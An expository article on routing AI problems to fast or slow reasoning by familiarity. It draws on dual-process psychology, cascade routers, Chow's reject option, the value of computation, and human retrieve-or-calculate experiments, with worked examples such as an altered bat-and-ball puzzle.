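# Routing AI problems to fast or slow reasoning by familiarity

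## What it means to route a problem by familiarity

Routing means choosing how an AI system will answer each problem. A chatbot, for example, can reply at once or write out pages of reasoning first. The reasoning changes the answer to some questions, but on others it only adds delay and expense. Routing by familiarity means choosing based on how closely a new problem resembles problems the system has handled before. A familiar problem gets a quick answer, on the assumption that the system already has the answer or the method, and an unfamiliar one gets the longer reasoning. This can fail when a problem looks very much like an old one but has a different answer.

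### Two paths and a router

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every token takes a complete pass through the network, as Roitman notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), so the length of the output largely determines how long the user waits. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hides their text from developers who build on its models but bills for them as output. It says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and reply combined. If the room runs out before the reply begins, the developer pays for the reasoning and gets no visible reply. Even a short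 response can be mostly reasoning. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, has 348 output tokens, of which 312 are reasoning.

On the fast path, a system answers directly, without written reasoning, with a small model, or by looking up a stored case. On the slow path, it answers after step-by-step reasoning, a search through candidate solutions, or a call to a larger model. One model can supply both paths. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) introduced the company's slow path as the same model with more time, and explained why users might want that option by contrasting a question about today's date with a cryptic crossword. *Beyond Speedup* (2026), a paper on reusing a model's stored computations, gets a fast path out of a reasoning model by placing an empty reasoning section after the user's question, so that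 the model goes straight on to the answer.

In practice, the fast and slow paths are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *ODAR* (2026), which routes problems between a fast and a slow model, lets the fast model take up to three intermediate steps but instructs it to prioritize retrieval and pattern matching over deliberation. Allowing fewer steps reduced accuracy on questions that chain several facts together, while allowing more added delay without improving accuracy.

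The router, which chooses between the fast and slow paths, can be a separate program, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) or the language model itself. Users and developers can often influence this choice through an effort level, a setting for how readily and how long the model reasons. A router can cause under-thinking, where the model takes the fast path when reasoning would have helped, or over-thinking, where the model reasons when doing so adds nothing or does harm.

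### Where the vocabulary comes from

The distinction between quick and slow answers comes from psychology, where theories of two kinds of thinking date from the 1970s. One kind is rapid and automatic, while the other is slow and deliberate and relies heavily on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. Theorists have given the pair many names, and Evans (2008) lists several, including automatic and controlled, heuristic and analytic, and associative and rule-based. The associative version, from the psychologist Steven Sloman, comes closest to familiarity because its fast process works by similarity. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and Daniel Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* spread them in 2011. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich argue that the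 fast process supplies a default answer, which the slow process may override.

AI researchers borrowed the System 1 and System 2 labels as an analogy, but they apply them differently. In the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), fast thinking is associative lookup and slow thinking is multi-step reasoning, so a language model that answers directly is doing System 1 thinking. Roitman calls language models System 2 machines because they produce text token by token, and keeps System 1 for models that return a decision in one pass or a few. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer, adjusted the answers to similar lengths (82 and 84 tokens on average), and trained models to prefer one kind or the other. Their System 1 is therefore a style of reasoning more than a speed. The terms fast path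 and slow path are clearer because they describe only what the system does before it answers. They also imply no view of the human mind, which is useful because critics doubt that two distinct systems exist, and Evans and Stanovich have themselves dropped the System 1 and System 2 labels.

### Familiarity, difficulty and confidence

A router can choose between fast and slow reasoning based on a problem's familiarity, its difficulty, or a confidence signal. Familiarity is how closely the problem resembles what the system has seen before. Difficulty is how likely a given system is to get the problem wrong. A confidence signal is a number or internal state that the router treats as the chance that the fast answer is right. The three are often correlated, since people and machines tend to be accurate and confident on things they have seen a lot. But a small change to a famous puzzle can make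 a system more likely to get it wrong while the puzzle still looks familiar.

In the usual version, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind, 10 cents for the ball, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Psychologists have used the puzzle for about twenty years, and it has spread through books and web pages, usually with the solution. If a language model was trained on a large share of the web, its training data probably includes many copies of the puzzle.

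Now change a few words. The bat and the ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00. The ball costs 10 cents, by a single subtraction. For anyone who works from the words as they stand, this puzzle is easier than the original. It is also almost as familiar, because nearly every word is the same, and the answer that familiarity brings back is 5 cents, which is now wrong. A router that goes by familiarity would send the altered puzzle to the fast path, and if the fast path runs on recall, the system gets an easy problem wrong. (Whether any particular model falls for this is a separate matter, which only a test can settle.)

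The example also shows why difficulty is relative to a system. The altered puzzle is easier than the original for a system that does the arithmetic, but harder for one that matches the question to a stored answer. Confidence could go either way. A system that recalls 5 cents without any competing answer will look sure of it. In another system, the missing "more than the ball" might lower the confidence signal enough to send the problem to the slow path. Something similar happens in people. In the experiment in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), people who gave the tempting wrong answer to the usual puzzle were less confident in it than in their answer to a control version with no such temptation, so their confidence carried some information about their error.

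Some unfamiliar problems also don't need slow reasoning. The sum of two long random numbers is almost certainly new to any system, but a system with a calculator will get it right. A router that chose fast reasoning only for familiar problems would use slow reasoning here for no benefit.

Confidence is the easiest of these to turn into a rule, since it comes as a number. The designer sets a threshold, and any problem whose fast answer falls below it goes to the slow path. This works as intended only if the number is trustworthy. A confidence signal is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct. A router also needs discrimination, which is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. Roitman gives the example of a spam filter that rates every message 60% likely to be spam, in a mailbox where 60% of messages are spam. The filter is perfectly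 calibrated but can't tell spam from other messages.

### Where the router can sit

A router can act before any answer exists, after a fast answer, or inside the model. Its position determines what evidence it can use.

Some routers choose a path from the question alone, before any answer exists. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) puts several well-known designs in this group. Hybrid LLM predicts how difficult a query is and sends it to a small or a large model accordingly, and RouteLLM learns to choose between a weaker and a stronger model from data on which answers people preferred. A familiarity check also fits here, since comparing a new question with stored ones requires no answer. Routing this way saves computation because each problem takes only one path, but the router has to choose that path without seeing an answer. A familiarity check would also struggle with the altered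 bat-and-ball puzzle if it compared questions by overall wording, because the two versions are so similar.

A router that sits after a fast answer can inspect that answer. The usual name for this arrangement is a cascade: the system tries the fast path first and escalates if the result looks doubtful. He and Feng built one for mathematics problems, and its workings are typical enough to follow in detail. A model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) writes a short final answer without showing any working. A second, separate program, the controller, then reads the question and the answer along with some measurements of how the answer came about. These include how probable the model rated its own tokens, how far its preferred tokens stood ahead of the alternatives, and whether the answer is in a usable format. From all this the controller estimates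 how much better the slow answer would be and how much it would cost, and combines them in a score:

score = expected gain in quality − λ × expected cost of reasoning

The weight λ reflects how much the operator wants to avoid the expense of slow reasoning. If the score reaches the threshold, the system withholds the fast answer and calls a reasoning model, also of about seven billion parameters. Otherwise it returns the fast answer. The threshold applies to expected benefit rather than confidence alone, which is sensible because escalating a doubtful answer doesn't help if the reasoning model would fail too. He and Feng trained the controller on problems that both models had already attempted, so it had examples of when slow reasoning corrected a wrong fast answer. They then set the threshold on 2,000 further problems under a cap on slow calls. The drawback of a cascade is that every escalated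 problem has to go through both models.

The third possibility is to have no separate router. Anthropic says its Claude models decide for each request whether to reason and how much, so one conversation can include replies with and without reasoning. The effort level influences this decision. At the default, "high", the model almost always reasons, while at "low" it skips reasoning on simple tasks. A request in the user's message for a direct answer also influences it. In principle, a router inside the model could use everything the model computes about the problem, which is more than an outside program gets. The drawback is that outsiders cannot examine the decision separately. A developer can count how often the model reasons and compare the quality of the answers, but has no score or threshold to inspect.

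### What most routers actually judge

Many routers use cues other than familiarity, such as the complexity of the request. Anthropic names this cue, contrasting a plain factual question with a multi-step mathematics problem. OpenAI likewise says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and think harder on complex ones. Complexity here means roughly how many steps a problem seems to need. It is a guess at difficulty based on how the problem looks, and it can be wrong, since a system may reliably solve a long problem and fail on a short one.

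Other designs estimate difficulty from results. To train its switch between fast and slow thinking, *Beyond Speedup* labels 7,500 problems by which path solved them. Both paths were right on 3,753 problems, only the slow path was right on 860, and neither was right on 2,887. The labels don't depend on whether the model had seen a similar problem before. Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to when slow reasoning helps. The 2,887 problems that neither path solved have the highest difficulty rating, so a router that simply sent the hardest problems to the slow path would waste much of that reasoning.

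Ziabari and colleagues choose between two models' answers by confidence. They measure the entropy of each model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on one. They average the entropy over the whole answer, add a term for how much it fluctuates, and keep the answer with the lower total. This can improve accuracy, but it cannot save computation because both models must answer before the method can choose.

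Familiarity may still influence routing indirectly. If a fast path succeeds mainly on problems like those in its training data, a router that learns from those successes will learn to send familiar-looking problems to the fast path, even if its designers call the cue something else. On the altered bat-and-ball puzzle, a router that judges complexity would pick the fast path because there are only two prices and one question, and a router that judges familiarity would pick it too. The system would then answer 10 cents if its fast path did the subtraction, or 5 cents if it recalled the answer to the original puzzle.

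## When slow reasoning is worth its cost

Complexity, familiarity and confidence are all proxies for how much slow reasoning would improve the answer relative to the extra time and compute it takes. This comparison can be written as a short formula, under which a quick answer is sometimes the better choice even for a very hard problem.

### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer is worth V and a wrong one is worth nothing. On a given problem the fast path is right with probability p_f and the slow path with probability p_s. The slow path costs c more, counting money and delay in the same units as V. On average the fast path yields p_f V and the slow path yields p_s V − c, so reasoning pays when

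(p_s − p_f)V > c

Dividing by V and rearranging gives a threshold on the fast path's chance of being right:

reason if p_f < p_s − c/V

With V = 1, p_s = 0.90 and c = 0.10, the threshold is 0.80. The first two rows below apply these numbers to a problem the fast path handles well and to one it handles badly. In the last row both paths usually fail, so p_s is different, which changes the threshold.

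| Problem | p_f | p_s | Threshold | Fast path yields | Slow path yields | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well handled | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | fast |
| Doubtful | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | slow |
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | fast |

The system should answer the very hard problem immediately, even though it gets it wrong nine times out of ten. Slow reasoning would fix the answer to one such problem in twenty, a gain of 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 penalty for using it. The rule therefore depends on the expected gain from reasoning, and difficulty matters only if it affects that gain. A router that used a threshold of 0.80 for every problem would send this one to the slow path, for an expected net loss of 0.05.

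Wrong answers often do harm. If each one costs L, the fast path yields p_f V − (1 − p_f)L and the slow path yields p_s V − (1 − p_s)L − c. Turning a wrong answer into a right one now gains V and also avoids L, so the threshold becomes

reason if p_f < p_s − c/(V + L)

With L = 4, the threshold for the first two problems rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The very hard problem now goes to slow reasoning, because a gain of 0.05 in accuracy is worth 0.25. The threshold stays at or below p_s however large L is, so slow reasoning is never the better choice on a problem where it is less accurate than fast reasoning.

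At L = 4, both paths also yield a loss on the very hard problem (−3.50 for the fast path and −3.35 for the slow one), so the user would be better off with no answer.

### Chow's reject option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should withhold its answer. The system computes the probability of each possible class for an input, and rejects the input if the highest probability, p, falls below a threshold. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should reject when p < 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class case with d = 0.2, where the classifier predicts "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between.

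When the fast path rejects a problem, the slow path handles it. The rejection cost, d, is the cost of reasoning plus the probability that reasoning fails too. In the worked example each is 0.10, so d = 0.20 and Chow's threshold is 0.80, the same as before. But this form of Chow's rule uses one value of d for every input, which in effect assumes that the slow path is equally reliable on all of them, and for the very hard problem d is 0.95.

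Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability of the most likely answer is above the threshold. At d = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 for "positive" lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. A router likewise needs to know only whether p_f is above or below its threshold. Errors in the probabilities matter when they move a problem across the threshold, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best tradeoff.

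Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which gives the share of inputs rejected at each threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 rejects another 2% of inputs. About a fifth of those would have been errors, so the error rate falls by about 0.4 percentage points. An operator with accurate probabilities could forecast the error rate this way without marking any answers.

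### What a cascade saves

The cost of a cascade also depends on the share of problems it escalates. If the fast path costs 1, the slow path costs 10 and the cascade escalates a share e of problems, the average cost per problem is 1 + 10e. Using the slow path for every problem costs 10 each, so the cascade is cheaper when e is below 0.9. At e = 0.3 it costs 4, and at e = 1 it costs 11. The saving shrinks when the paths are closer in price. If the slow path costs 2, the cascade is cheaper only when e is below 0.5.

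A router that chooses from the question alone costs 1 + 9e, plus the cost of running the router. At e = 0.3, a cascade costs 0.3 units more before counting the router, a small increase for being able to base the decision on an actual answer. In a cascade, the fast answer has already been produced when the decision is made, so c is the full cost of reasoning. For a router that chooses beforehand, c is the cost of reasoning minus the cost of a fast answer.

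A cascade can also improve accuracy. Suppose 70% of problems have p_f = 0.95, the other 30% have p_f = 0.60, and the slow path gets 0.90 on both kinds. Always answering fast is right 84.5% of the time, and always reasoning is right 90% of the time. A cascade that escalated exactly the 30% with low p_f would be right 93.5% of the time, at a cost of 4. It beats constant reasoning only because the slow path in this example is less accurate than the fast path on the other 70%. If the two paths were equally accurate on those problems, the cascade would match the accuracy of constant reasoning and still save 60% of the cost.

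In *Beyond Speedup*, about 11.5% of the labeled problems were solved only by the slow path. A router that could identify these problems perfectly in advance would escalate only them, use 2.15 units per problem at the rates above, and match the accuracy of always reasoning. Real routers can't do this, so the resulting savings are an upper limit on what routing could save on that set.

### The value of computation

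The discussion so far has treated slow reasoning as a single choice, but reasoning proceeds in steps, and a system could decide after each step whether to take another. The idea of choosing computations by how much they should improve a decision goes back to Matheson and to I. J. Good in 1968. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it its standard form in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computing. When no available computation has a positive value, the system stops and acts. In *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) defined the expected value of computation in terms of how further computing is likely to change the system's probabilities about the world.

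On this account, a computation that has no chance of changing the answer, now or later, is worth nothing, even if it makes the system more certain. But estimating a computation's value by looking only one step ahead can mislead. Suppose a system favors answer A over answer B at odds of 4 to 1, and each check multiplies the odds by three in one direction or the other. One check against A leaves the odds at 4 to 3, so A still wins and the check looks useless. Two checks against A make the odds 4 to 9, and B wins. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that whenever the one-step rule says to compute, the best policy computes too. The best policy sometimes also computes when the one-step rule says to stop, so the rule tends to stop too early. A router that estimated the value of reasoning from the effect of a short burst could use too little reasoning for the same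 reason.

Hay and colleagues also showed that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In one of their examples, a system chooses between an option with a known success rate and one whose rate it can only estimate by simulation. If each simulation costs c, the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 of them, or 22 when c = 0.01. A similar limit applies to routing. Perfect reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer from p_f to 1, so if a right answer is worth V = 1 and the slow path costs c = 0.10, even a perfect slow path isn't worth calling once p_f passes 0.90.

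The bound holds for the average and can fail for a particular problem. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose rate is either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. After equal numbers of simulated successes and failures the system is back where it started, and if one more simulation was worth running then, it is worth running now. The best policy can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In this model a long and inconclusive stretch of reasoning is no reason to stop, because the cost is already sunk. (A language model that had started to repeat itself would be a different case, since its further steps would bring no new evidence.)

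### Choosing by uncertainty

Animals also choose between an easy, practiced response and an effortful calculation. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenter makes the pellet less attractive, for example by feeding the rats beforehand, and tests whether they still press when no food arrives. Moderately trained rats press less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing unless the task offers two actions that lead to two different foods.

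*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained this pattern with a model of two controllers. A cache, which corresponds closely to a fast path, stores a single number for each action, the reward it tends to bring in the long run, but doesn't record which food that reward was. A tree search, which corresponds closely to a slow path, works out the consequences of each action step by step. Each controller keeps a probability distribution over the value of an action, and the one with the smaller variance decides.

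Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates have the smaller variance early in training. But each step of the search adds some computational noise, while the cache only looks up a stored number. After long training on the simple task, the cache therefore controls the lever press, which is one step further from the food, while tree search still controls entering the magazine. With two actions and two foods, experience is spread more thinly and tree search controls both actions. Daw and colleagues' simulations reproduced this general pattern in the rats' behavior, which shows that arbitration by uncertainty is enough to produce it. They did not fit the exact numbers, and they acknowledge limited evidence about how a brain would compare the uncertainties.

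Their rule is close to the decision rule with c set to zero. Tree search loses control because its estimate is noisier, and the time it takes doesn't count against it, although Daw and colleagues note that a fuller model could weigh time or calories against better estimates. Uncertainty in their rule also differs from the chance of being wrong. If a controller has an exact estimate that an action is rewarded half the time, it has no uncertainty in this sense, but a router would treat a fast answer with a 50% chance of being right as doubtful.

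The extensively trained rat shows the weakness of the arrangement. When the food loses its value, the cached number and its variance don't change, so the cache stays in control and the rat works for food it no longer wants. The variance was low because the rat had long experience of the old situation, much as familiarity with the original bat-and-ball puzzle comes from experience of the original answer.

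### Familiarity in an economic model of choice

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, include familiarity explicitly. In their model a person choosing from a set of options deliberates with probability α and then picks the best one. Otherwise System 1 chooses at random, with each option's chance proportional to a weight that can reflect how useful, noticeable or familiar it is:

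chance of choosing x = (1 − α) × (weight of x ÷ total weight) + α × (1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0)

Suppose a shopper compares a familiar brand of weight 3 with a better but unfamiliar brand of weight 1, and the chance of deliberating, α, is 0.4. The shopper buys the familiar brand 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the time. Doubling its weight to 6 raises that to about 51%, but the chance of deliberating stays at 40% because α is constant in the basic model. Familiarity therefore affects what the fast path picks but not whether the shopper uses it. An extension lets α vary with the set of options.

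Masatlioglu and Vu also define a condition they call consistency, under which System 1's weights rank every pair of options in the same order as deliberate preference. Fast choices are then noisy but tend to favor the option that deliberation would. When the more familiar option is the worse one, consistency fails and the fast path favors it. They proved that α, the weights and the preference ranking can all be recovered from choices among pairs and triples of options, so an observer could in principle estimate how often people deliberate without measuring response times.

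### When familiarity can stand in for p_f

A familiarity-based router answers fast when a problem's familiarity score reaches a cutoff. Its choices match the decision rule's if and only if p_f is at least p_s − c/(V + L) for every problem at or above the cutoff and less than that for every problem below it. The score need not be a probability, because the router only checks whether it reaches the cutoff.

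In practice, this requires p_f to rise with familiarity. It also requires that p_s, the stakes and the resources reasoning uses don't vary enough between problems to reverse the choice. The designer also has to set the cutoff using measured results on the kind of problems the system will meet. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set similar conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, namely a regular environment and enough practice to learn its regularities.

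Routing by familiarity can fail in three ways. With a calculator, p_f is close to 1 even on sums the system has never seen. A familiar question about a drug dose might have p_f = 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.80 when errors are harmless but below the 0.88 needed when L = 4. No familiarity cutoff can separate the two bat-and-ball puzzles, which are almost equally familiar, even if the fast path gets only one of them right.

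A familiarity router can still be the right choice on average, even if it does badly on altered copies of familiar problems. Suppose that among very familiar problems the fast path is right on 95% of the originals and 10% of the altered copies, while the slow path is right on 90% of both but incurs a penalty of 0.10. If 5% of these problems are altered, the fast path scores about 0.91 on the whole group, compared with 0.80 for the slow path after the penalty. Once altered copies make up more than about 18% of the group, the fast path falls below 0.80 and the router should send the whole group to the slow path. The share of altered copies depends on who submits the problems, and someone who wanted the system to fail could send only altered copies.

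### The cost of deciding whether to think

The decision rule takes p_f and p_s as given, but estimating them takes computation too. Horvitz and Breese (1990) pointed out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources used to reason about reasoning are no longer available for solving the problem. Deciding how much computation to use on that reasoning also takes computation, and so on without end. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that people in daily life stop after finitely many steps, and takes the philosophical problem to be what makes stopping rational.

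In Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), an agent can take $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent has all the information needed to choose but may not have worked out what it implies. The agent can also try to find out, or look for a better method of finding out. Lipman proved that if a theorist keeps adding such options, the process eventually reaches a set that already contains every way of improving the choice. The agent can then pick whichever option looks best, so it is consistent to model a limited reasoner as choosing optimally. The proof doesn't give engineers a procedure, because it is the theorist who goes through the sequence, not the agent.

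Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, come closer to a practical answer. They note that deciding how to deliberate is often harder than the original problem, so they look for the best program a given machine can run across all the situations it will face, rather than the best deliberation for each decision. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a related reply, the "way of indirection", in which philosophers judge behavior by whether the process that produced it was rational. He and Feng took an engineering approach and trained their controller in advance, so much of the work of learning when to think had to be done only once.

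The router also uses computation on each problem, and the earlier mixture of problems shows how much it can use. Suppose each unit of computation subtracts 0.01 from the yield, so the fast path subtracts 0.01 and the slow path 0.10. Always answering fast then yields 0.835 per problem, always reasoning yields 0.80, and the perfect cascade yields 0.895 before counting the router's own computation. A perfect router therefore gains at most 0.06 per problem over always answering fast, equal to six units of computation, and a router that makes mistakes gains less. A familiarity check could stay within that limit if it only compares a question with stored ones, but a language model that wrote several paragraphs about whether to reason could use up the whole gain.

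## How people decide whether to recall or to work it out

People also need a way to decide, with little effort, whether to recall an answer or work it out. Someone asked for 23 × 27, for example, can search memory or do the multiplication on paper. In psychology experiments, people made this choice in well under a second and based it mainly on how familiar the question looked, even when they didn't know the answer.

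### Retrieve or calculate

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people a long series of arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers. Some problems were repeated many times, so people gradually learned the answers. For each problem they saw, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was meant to be too short to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. The payment strongly favored correct retrieval. In a later version by Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, a correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, because without a strong incentive people would have always calculated to be safe.

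Choosing to retrieve is a sign of what psychologists call a feeling of knowing, the belief that an answer is in memory and can be retrieved. In Schunn and colleagues' first experiment, this feeling was usually right, even though people took less than 650 milliseconds on average to choose. They were correct about two thirds of the time when they chose to retrieve and nearly 90% of the time when they calculated. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match between choosing to retrieve and being able to do so was 0.82 for multiplication, which is good for such a quick judgment.

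People could be this accurate because they glimpse the answer or because they recognize the question. The two are hard to tell apart, since solving 23 × 27 again makes the numbers more familiar and also strengthens the memory of the answer. Reder and Ritter separated them by varying how often people saw the parts of a problem independently of how often they saw the whole problem. In the clearest case, people see 23 × 27 many times and then see the same numbers with a different operator, so the question looks familiar but they have never worked out its answer. The altered bat-and-ball puzzle also looks like a familiar question but needs a new answer.

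Their first experiment paired multiplication with addition, but many people chose to retrieve every addition problem and then tried to add fast enough to meet the deadline. The second replaced addition with an invented operation called sharp, written #. In Schunn and colleagues' version of it, 52 # 34 means adding the tens digits (8), adding the units digits (6), multiplying the two sums and 3 together (144), and keeping the last two digits (44). People practiced 18 problems over 200 trials, with switched problems mixed in. They chose to retrieve as often for switched problems as for practiced ones. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choices better than whether they knew the answer.

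Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people they analyzed, the activity for correct retrievals differed from the activity for calculations as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Nine other people, who never retrieved a correct answer in time, did not show this difference. Signs of recollection usually appear only after about 400 milliseconds, so the timing fits a quick check of familiarity better than a search of memory. But the sample is small, and the recordings show only that the signal accompanied the choice.

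### Familiar questions without learned answers

On the switched problems, someone who mistakes 23 # 27 for 23 × 27 might start to recall 621, the answer to the old problem, and choose to retrieve because of that rather than because the question looked familiar. To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues included problems that people saw often but seldom answered. On five of every seven showings, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen, and either choice earned 2 points. People became familiar with these questions but mostly didn't learn the answers, which they knew on about 10% of trials, compared with 26% for the other problems.

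People chose to retrieve more and more often as their exposure to a problem increased. If a glimpse of some answer drove the choice, they should have kept choosing to calculate. Once Schunn and colleagues controlled for the total time a person had spent looking at a problem, it made no difference whether people usually or rarely answered that problem. The analysis covered about 5,000 choices by 20 people.

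This result also counts against two other theories of how people choose. In one, people always try memory first and calculate only if that fails, like a cascade. In the other, from the psychologist Gordon Logan, memory and calculation race, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. In both theories the outcome depends on stored answers, so a question that disappears before anyone answers it should not affect later choices.

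Schunn and colleagues then tested whether familiarity lasts overnight. On the first day, people did 300 trials of 16 problems. A day later they practiced new problems, mixed with old ones whose operators had been switched. Switching the operators of problems from the same day had no detectable effect on whether people chose to recall the answer or work it out, although they knew the answers to only about 3% of these switched problems.

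The evidence after 24 hours is weaker. People chose to retrieve slightly more often when they had seen the original problem more often, but the differences were not statistically significant. After Schunn and colleagues removed seven people who chose to retrieve almost never or far too readily, the trend was close to significant. A regression gave a stronger result. How often someone had chosen to retrieve a problem on the first day predicted their choice on its switched version (a correlation of 0.71), and how often they had actually retrieved its answer did not improve the prediction. But the regression seems to pool 25 people's choices on 16 problems each without allowing for differences between people, so some of the correlation may come from people who favored retrieval on both days, whatever the problem.

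### How a question comes to feel familiar

A familiarity check is useful only if it takes less effort than trying to remember the answer, and it isn't obvious why it would. Schunn and colleagues explained this with a computer model of memory as a network. The network has a node for each number, operator, problem and answer. Links run from the numbers and operators to the problems that contain them, and from the problems to their answers.

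Every node has a resting strength, which grows with exposure and fades with time:

strength = 5 × the sum of t^(−0.175) over all past exposures

Here t is the number of trials since an exposure. One exposure adds 5 at first, about 2.2 after 100 trials, and about 1.1 after 4,800 trials, the number Schunn and colleagues used to represent a day's delay. The effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. Links gain and lose strength in a similar way.

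When a problem appears, each of its parts receives 50 units of activation and divides them among its links in proportion to their strength. The activation that reaches a problem's node adds to its resting strength. If each number belongs to two problems, each operator belongs to eight, and all links are equally strong, the node for 23 × 27 receives 25 units from each number and about 6 from the multiplication sign. If the screen shows 23 # 27 instead, the node for 23 × 27 still receives 50 of its usual 56 units. According to the model, switching operators fooled people because each operator occurs in so many problems that it adds little activation to any one of them.

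The model then converts the activation A of the most active problem node into a chance of choosing to retrieve:

chance of retrieving = N((A − T) ÷ 45)

N gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and T is the person's threshold, between 30 and 200. The chance is one half when A = T. Losing 6 units lowers it by at most about 5.5 percentage points, which would be hard to see in the data.

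In this model, the familiarity check takes almost no extra processing. Activation has to reach the problem's node before it can go on to the answer, so the feeling of knowing is a by-product of reading the question. Schunn and colleagues fitted the model to Reder and Ritter's data, where it explained 85% of the variation in people's choices. With only the settings for each person changed, it explained 69% in their own first experiment. Much of the fit comes from the personal thresholds. When they shuffled the model's predictions among each person's trials, leaving only that person's general readiness to retrieve, the shuffled predictions still explained 54% of the variation in Reder and Ritter's data.

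Factors other than familiarity also influenced the choice. A few people almost never chose to retrieve for one of the two operators, however often they had seen a problem, so the model needed an extra rule for them. In earlier work by Reder, the choice also depended on advice about which strategy was likely to work and on the person's recent success with retrieval.

### What happens after the first feeling

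A person who searches memory may find only fragments, such as a first letter or a related name. The feeling of knowing can then rest on those fragments as well as on the question. Asher Koriat proposed in 1993 that this feeling grows with the number of clues that come to mind and how easily they come, whether or not they are correct. In one of his experiments, people studied a string of letters, recalled what they could, and judged whether they would recognize the whole string. The more letters they recalled, right or wrong, the more confident they were that they would recognize it. Their judgments were still fairly accurate, because the recalled letters were more often right than wrong.

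For a while, psychologists treated familiarity and partial clues as competing explanations for the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found that showing people the cue words beforehand raised their feeling of knowing without improving recall. Having people generate the answers during study improved recall without changing the feeling. In another experiment, with general-knowledge questions, though, exposure to the answers also raised the feeling.

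In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that the two explanations apply in sequence. Familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches memory at all. The clues that come to mind matter later, and mainly when the question was familiar enough to prompt a search. They tested this with general-knowledge questions, varying how familiar the wording was and how much information the question tended to bring to mind. Both raised the feeling of knowing, but the amount of information mattered mostly for familiar questions. The same pattern appeared when people delayed their judgments but not when they judged immediately, as expected if clues take time to come to mind.

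Searching memory can also strengthen a mistaken feeling of knowing. When Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in, none correctly answered Connecticut, and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states in all. Those who gave no answer still felt too strongly that they knew it. The question is familiar and brings plenty to mind, and both cues can make people feel they know an answer they don't.

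### What starts deliberation

In the arithmetic task, the experimenter tells people that they must choose between recalling the answer and working it out, but in everyday reasoning people get no such prompt. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the usual theories don't explain how people switch from fast to slow thinking. In his example, a person wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a better chance of winning (10% versus 9%), yet people often pick the large tray because it has more red marbles.

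On the traditional account, intuition responds to the number of red marbles, and only deliberation considers the proportions. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity, because it means intuition can't produce the correct answer. If it holds, a person whose intuition favors the large tray detects no conflict and so has no reason to stop and think. Deliberation could reveal the conflict, but only if it had already started.

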